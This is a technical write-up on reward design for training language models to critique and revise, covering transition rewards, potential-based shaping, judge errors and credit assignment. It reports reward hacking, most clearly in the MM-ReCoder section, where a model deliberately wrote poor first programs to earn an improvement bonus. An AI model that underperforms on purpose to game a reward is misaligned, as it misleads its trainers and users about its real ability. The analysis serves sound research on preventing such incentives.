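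The table compares three rules. The first adds up ReCrit's transition rewards, the second adds up the changes in a quality score, and the third counts only the last version's score. Here a correct version scores 1 and an incorrect one scores 0.

| Four versions | Sum of transition rewards | Sum of score changes | Last score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong, right, right, right | 2.2 | +1 | 1 |
| right, right, right, right | 1.8 | 0 | 1 |
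| right, wrong, right, right | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| wrong, wrong, wrong, right | 0.8 | +1 | 1 |
| wrong, right, right, wrong | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

### Adding up transition rewards

With ReCrit's weights, over a chain of three critiques, an actor that corrects a wrong first answer and then keeps it right earns 1.0 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.2. An actor that is right throughout earns 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The difference of 0.4 is the reward for a correction minus the reward for staying right, and it is the same for a chain of any length.

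As in ReCrit itself, this incentive to start with a wrong answer matters only if the reward also trains the first answer. Suppose each revision corrects a wrong answer with probability p, and right answers stay right. A wrong start then breaks even when:

1.0 × p − 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.6, so p ≈ 0.64

The threshold is the same for one revision or three. An actor that already knows the right answer could easily exceed it.

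An actor could also spoil a right answer in order to repair it. Over two steps, this earns the correction reward minus the degradation penalty, while keeping the answer earns the reward for staying right twice. Spoiling the answer therefore pays only if:

correction reward − degradation penalty > 2 × reward for staying right

Under ReCrit, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1.2, so the detour scores 1.2 points less than being right throughout. Weights chosen to encourage bolder revision could reverse this. With rewards of 1.0 for a correction and 0.2 for staying right, and a penalty of 0.5 for degradation, the detour in the table would score 0.7, compared with 0.6 for being right throughout.

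The sum can also give more weight to the intermediate versions than to the final one. A chain that ends with a wrong answer after two correct versions earns 0.6, the same as one that goes wrong along the way but ends with a correct answer. A correct answer also earns 0.6 for every extra round, so ten rounds would earn 6.0. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that such repeated bonuses can favour longer sequences. An actor that could request another critique might learn to keep asking, so the number of rounds should be fixed in advance.

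### Adding up changes in quality

For an essay, a judge can score each version instead of calling it right or wrong. If the four scores are q₀ to q₃, the changes add up to:

(q₁ − q₀) + (q₂ − q₁) + (q₃ − q₂) = q₃ − q₀

The middle scores cancel, so an essay that scores 8, 5, 8 and 8 earns 0, the same as one that stays at 8. Critics therefore can't gain reward by damaging an essay and then repairing it. They aren't penalized for it either, whereas ReCrit's weights subtract 1.2 points. The lack of a penalty is a drawback if a user might stop at the damaged version.

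This rule still rewards starting with a poor draft. An essay that improves from 3 to 6 earns 3 points, while one that improves from 7 to 9 earns only 2, even though it starts and finishes with a higher score.

### Potential-based reward shaping

The idea of rewarding changes in a score comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They studied which extra rewards can guide a learning system without changing which behaviour is best. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a simulated bicycle that was rewarded for moving towards a goal but not penalised for moving away, so it learned to circle its starting point.

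Ng and colleagues' solution gives every state a number, called its potential, and pays for the change:

F = γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state)

Φ is the potential and γ is the discount factor, which equals 1 when later rewards count as much as earlier ones. In that case, the values of F around any loop add up to zero. Adding F to the original reward lowers the long-run value of every action in a given state by the same amount, Φ(old state), so the best action remains the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of transition reward guarantees this without further assumptions about the task.

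If the potential is the judge's score for the current version, F with γ = 1 is the change in quality. But the guarantee doesn't cover the rule above, because the actor writes the first version itself, and subtracting that version's score gives the actor a reason to keep that score low.

Starting the count from the bare request, with a potential of 0, removes this incentive. The first answer then earns q₀, and the total becomes q₀ + (q₃ − q₀) = q₃, the same as under the rule that counts only the last version. Each step still has its own score change, which can help assign credit. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses the same cancellation to reduce a reward for reasoning steps to a score for the complete response.

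In tasks that end after a limited number of steps, the guarantee also requires every final state to have a potential of 0, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains. A strict version would therefore subtract q₃ at the end and add a separate reward for the quality of the finished essay. An inaccurate judge could then supply the potentials without changing which behaviour is best, though it might slow learning. If the same judge also supplied the final reward, its mistakes would change which behaviour earns the most reward.

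Updating the judge during training changes the potential, and *Length Value Model* (2026) cautions that the standard guarantee does not directly apply when the potential changes along with the model. Versions of the theory cover changing potentials, but the scores must still cancel. Keeping the same judge throughout a chain and reusing its scores is a simple way to ensure this.

### Deliberately poor first answers

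The incentive to start badly has appeared in practice. In *MM-ReCoder*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model to write a program that reproduces a chart. The model received the image its program produced, or an error message, and revised the program once. In one version of the reward, the model earned a bonus of 0.1 whenever the second program scored higher than the first.

The table shows results for several rewards. The scores, out of 100, measure how closely the text, colours, layout and chart type match the original.

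| Reward | First programs that ran (%) | First score | Second score | Revisions that repeated the first program (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second score only | 91.8 | 81.8 | 83.9 | 46.9 |
| Second score and bonus | 64.5 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 0.3 |
| Second score, bonus and half the first score | 96.5 | 85.0 | 85.5 | 55.6 |
| Second score only, in two stages | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.0 | 21.6 |

With the bonus, the model deliberately wrote very poor first programs. Its second programs were slightly better than those it wrote without the bonus, so testing only the second programs would not have revealed the problem.

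Including half the first score in the reward stopped this. Rewards in the experiment ran from 0 to 1, so lowering the first score by more than 0.2 lost more reward than the bonus added. But the model then repeated its first program more than half the time, and revision barely helped.

The two-stage method worked best. In the first stage, the model wrote several revisions of the same first program and was trained only on the revisions. In the second stage, it was trained on both the first program and the revision. This apparently taught the model to revise without giving it an incentive to write a bad first program.

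SCoRe, the earlier method that rewards improvement between two answers, might be expected to have the same problem. If r₁ and r₂ are the two scores, its total reward, leaving out a penalty for moving away from the original model, is:

r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) = (1 − α)r₁ + (1 + α)r₂

Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1, which makes the weight on the first score negative. The model's first-answer accuracy was still 60.0% both with and without the bonus. The penalty and an initial stage that kept first answers close to the original model's may both have helped prevent a drop, but the experiment doesn't test either explanation. A reward can therefore favour poor first answers without the model learning to give them.

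Another safeguard is to reward the first answer fully. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) had a model answer a question, argue against its own answer, rule on the objection and answer again. A right first answer earns 1 point. A right final answer usually earns 1 more, but it earns 2 if both the first answer and the objection's answer were wrong. If the final answer is wrong, the model loses 0.5 points for abandoning a right answer or rejecting a right objection.

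An actor earns 2 points if it is right throughout and 1 or 2 if it corrects a wrong answer, so it gains nothing by starting with a wrong answer. It earns a separate 0.4 points for ruling correctly on the objection. When other models challenged right answers, two models trained this way gave them up 25 and 36 percentage points less often on average than conventionally trained versions. The training used questions with answer keys and only one objection per question.

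### Scoring only the last version

Counting only the last score removes the direct reward for a poor start, but it also gives the first four chains in the table the same reward. Abbasloo and Cheng found that a model trained for accuracy alone increasingly abandoned right answers and then returned to them.

The last score also doesn't show which critique helped. If the last version scores well, every critic in the chain gets the same credit, including one whose advice made the work worse before a later critic corrected the problem. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes a similar problem in agents that search for information, where a reward at the end can give the last step too much credit and important earlier steps too little.

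### How judge errors accumulate

Suppose a judge's scores on a 10-point scale have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the judge scores each version once and training reuses that score, an error in a middle version raises one change and lowers the next by the same amount. Only the errors in the first and last scores remain:

standard deviation of the total = √2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.71

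This holds for any number of revisions. If the judge instead scores both versions again at every step, the errors no longer cancel. For n revisions, the standard deviation of the total error is √(2n) × 0.5, which is 1.22 points for three revisions and 2.24 for ten.

When scores are reused, a judge's error on an intermediate version cancels out of the total reward but still distorts the credit for individual critiques. If the judge overrates the second version by 1 point, the first critique gets 1 point too much and the second gets 1 point too little.

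Errors in right-or-wrong labels don't cancel in the sum of transition rewards. With the 10% error rate from the ReCrit example, all four labels are right in 66% of chains. If the judge labels both versions again at each transition, all six judgements are right in only 53% of chains. One false label on a middle version of an answer that was always right creates a false degradation and a false correction, which cuts the total reward from 1.8 to 0.6.

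Bias can also build up. If every fresh comparison favours the revised version by 0.3 points, three revisions gain 0.9 undeserved points and ten gain 3. Fresh comparisons can even reward an actor for switching back and forth between two versions. A judge might prefer the longer version because it is more complete, then the shorter one because it is more concise, so the actor could earn a reward for each switch.

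Reusing scores solves that problem but doesn't correct a judge that overrates the last version. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a case in which the same judge gave a model's work higher and higher scores while the work's true quality declined.

### Giving credit to individual critiques

A direct way to measure a critique's contribution is to replace it with a plain request to improve the text, rerun the rest of the chain and compare the final scores. The plain request is needed because the actor may improve the text without a critique. The later critics have to write new critiques because the text has changed. In the TAISCORE experiments, critiques written for other drafts helped less than giving no critique.

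For three critiques, this takes:

- three revisions and two new critiques to test the first
- two revisions and one new critique to test the second
- one revision to test the third

That makes nine extra outputs, compared with seven in the original chain (one answer, three critiques and three revisions). Testing each of n critiques once takes n² extra outputs, or 100 for a chain of ten critiques.

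One rerun is rarely enough to measure a critique's effect, because the actor and later critics may respond differently each time. Suppose final scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a critique adds 0.5 points on average. Measuring that effect with a standard error of 0.25 points takes 32 runs with the critique and 32 without it.

Replacing one critique at a time can give misleading results. If two critics point out the same flaw, replacing either critique may change nothing, so both appear useless. Testing every combination would require 8 versions of a chain with three critiques, but 1,024 for a chain with ten. A vote among critics, as in recursive self-critiquing, takes less computation but doesn't measure what each critic contributed.

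A compromise is to use the comparison from Kim and colleagues in each round, with four critiques of the same draft and one revision for each critique. The next round then continues from one of those revisions. Three rounds take 12 critiques and 12 revisions after the first answer, and the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

This method measures only a critique's immediate effect. If a critic suggests reorganising an essay, the score might fall from 5 to 4 before another critique helps raise it to 8. The first critique would receive a reward of -1 and the second +4, although the reorganisation may have made the later improvement possible. Completing the chain from every branch would capture that effect but take more compute.

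### Rewards for each turn

Other researchers estimate the value of each turn instead of rerunning it. Most of this work concerns agents that complete tasks in several steps:

- *MT-GRPO* gives early turns both their own reward and part of the reward for the final outcome, according to *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*.
- *TRACE* (2026) adds rewards for useful intermediate progress to the reward for the final outcome.
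- *VETTA* (2026) trains a small network to estimate values for whole turns and for individual tokens, then combines the two.

These methods could help assign credit to critiques, but in them an agent's turn isn't necessarily a revision of the same text. *ProCrit* (2026) is closer to critique-and-revise training. It rewards revisions for improving on their drafts and critics for the results of the revisions, but its task is detecting sarcasm, which has labelled answers.

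The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes *ITPO*, which researchers applied to more open-ended tasks, namely tutoring and recommendation conversations. ITPO infers rewards for individual turns from the outcome, and did about as well as separately trained turn-level critics with a fraction of the compute.

*R2-Write* (2026) trains models on open-ended writing. While the model plans its text, a judge gives each revision idea +1 if it fits a rubric and −1 if it conflicts with it. The method averages these process scores and combines the result with a reward for the final text. With averaging, five good ideas earn no more than two do, so the model can't raise this part of the reward just by proposing more ideas. But an idea can fit the rubric without improving the text, and the process score doesn't measure whether the text improved.

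### Training with text feedback

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, tested whether training with critiques, which they call RLTF, improves answers written without them. Llama-3.1-8B wrote an answer, received a critique from a much larger Qwen3 model and wrote a second answer. The basic multi-turn method added together the rewards for the two answers.

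One of their two new methods, self-distillation, trains the model to produce the second answer directly from the original request. It compares the second answer's reward with the average for the group's first answers:

advantage = reward for the second answer − average reward for first answers

If all the second answers score 8 and the first answers average 5, each second answer gets an advantage of +3. Standard GRPO would compare the second answers only with each other and give them all an advantage of 0, so the model would learn nothing from a critique that helped every time. The +3 is based on improvement over the first answers, but it reinforces only the text of the better answer, so it doesn't directly reward the poor draft before it.

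Song and colleagues considered subtracting each attempt's own first score, but warned that this could make the training signal noisier. If the judge's errors are independent, the difference between two scores has 1.41 times the error of a single score. Subtracting the average of eight scores instead reduces this to about 1.06 times.

The other method, feedback modelling, trains the model to predict the critique as well as to earn rewards. The table shows average scores on a 10-point scale for creative writing without feedback.

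| Training | LitBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.20 | 5.71 |
| GRPO on one answer | 6.83 | 5.92 |
| GRPO on both answers | 6.41 | 6.29 |
| Self-distillation | 8.80 | 6.71 |
| Feedback modelling | 8.40 | 6.39 |

Adding the rewards for both answers led to a lower score than ordinary GRPO on LitBench but a higher one on WritingBench. Both new methods did better on both tests. The models trained only on LitBench stories, which may explain why the gains were smaller on WritingBench's wider range of tasks. Language models judged the writing, so these scores don't show what human readers would prefer.

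The content of the critiques also mattered, at least on logic puzzles and mathematics. Self-distillation worked less well when the feedback showed only whether the first answer was correct.

The writing experiments trained models on one critique and one revision. Song and colleagues tested up to five rounds of self-feedback, but only on logic puzzles and mathematics, where the gains levelled off after a few rounds. Tang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with charts. Their final model, trained on only one revision, raised its average score from 83.5 to 86.5 over three revisions, but a fourth brought no gain.
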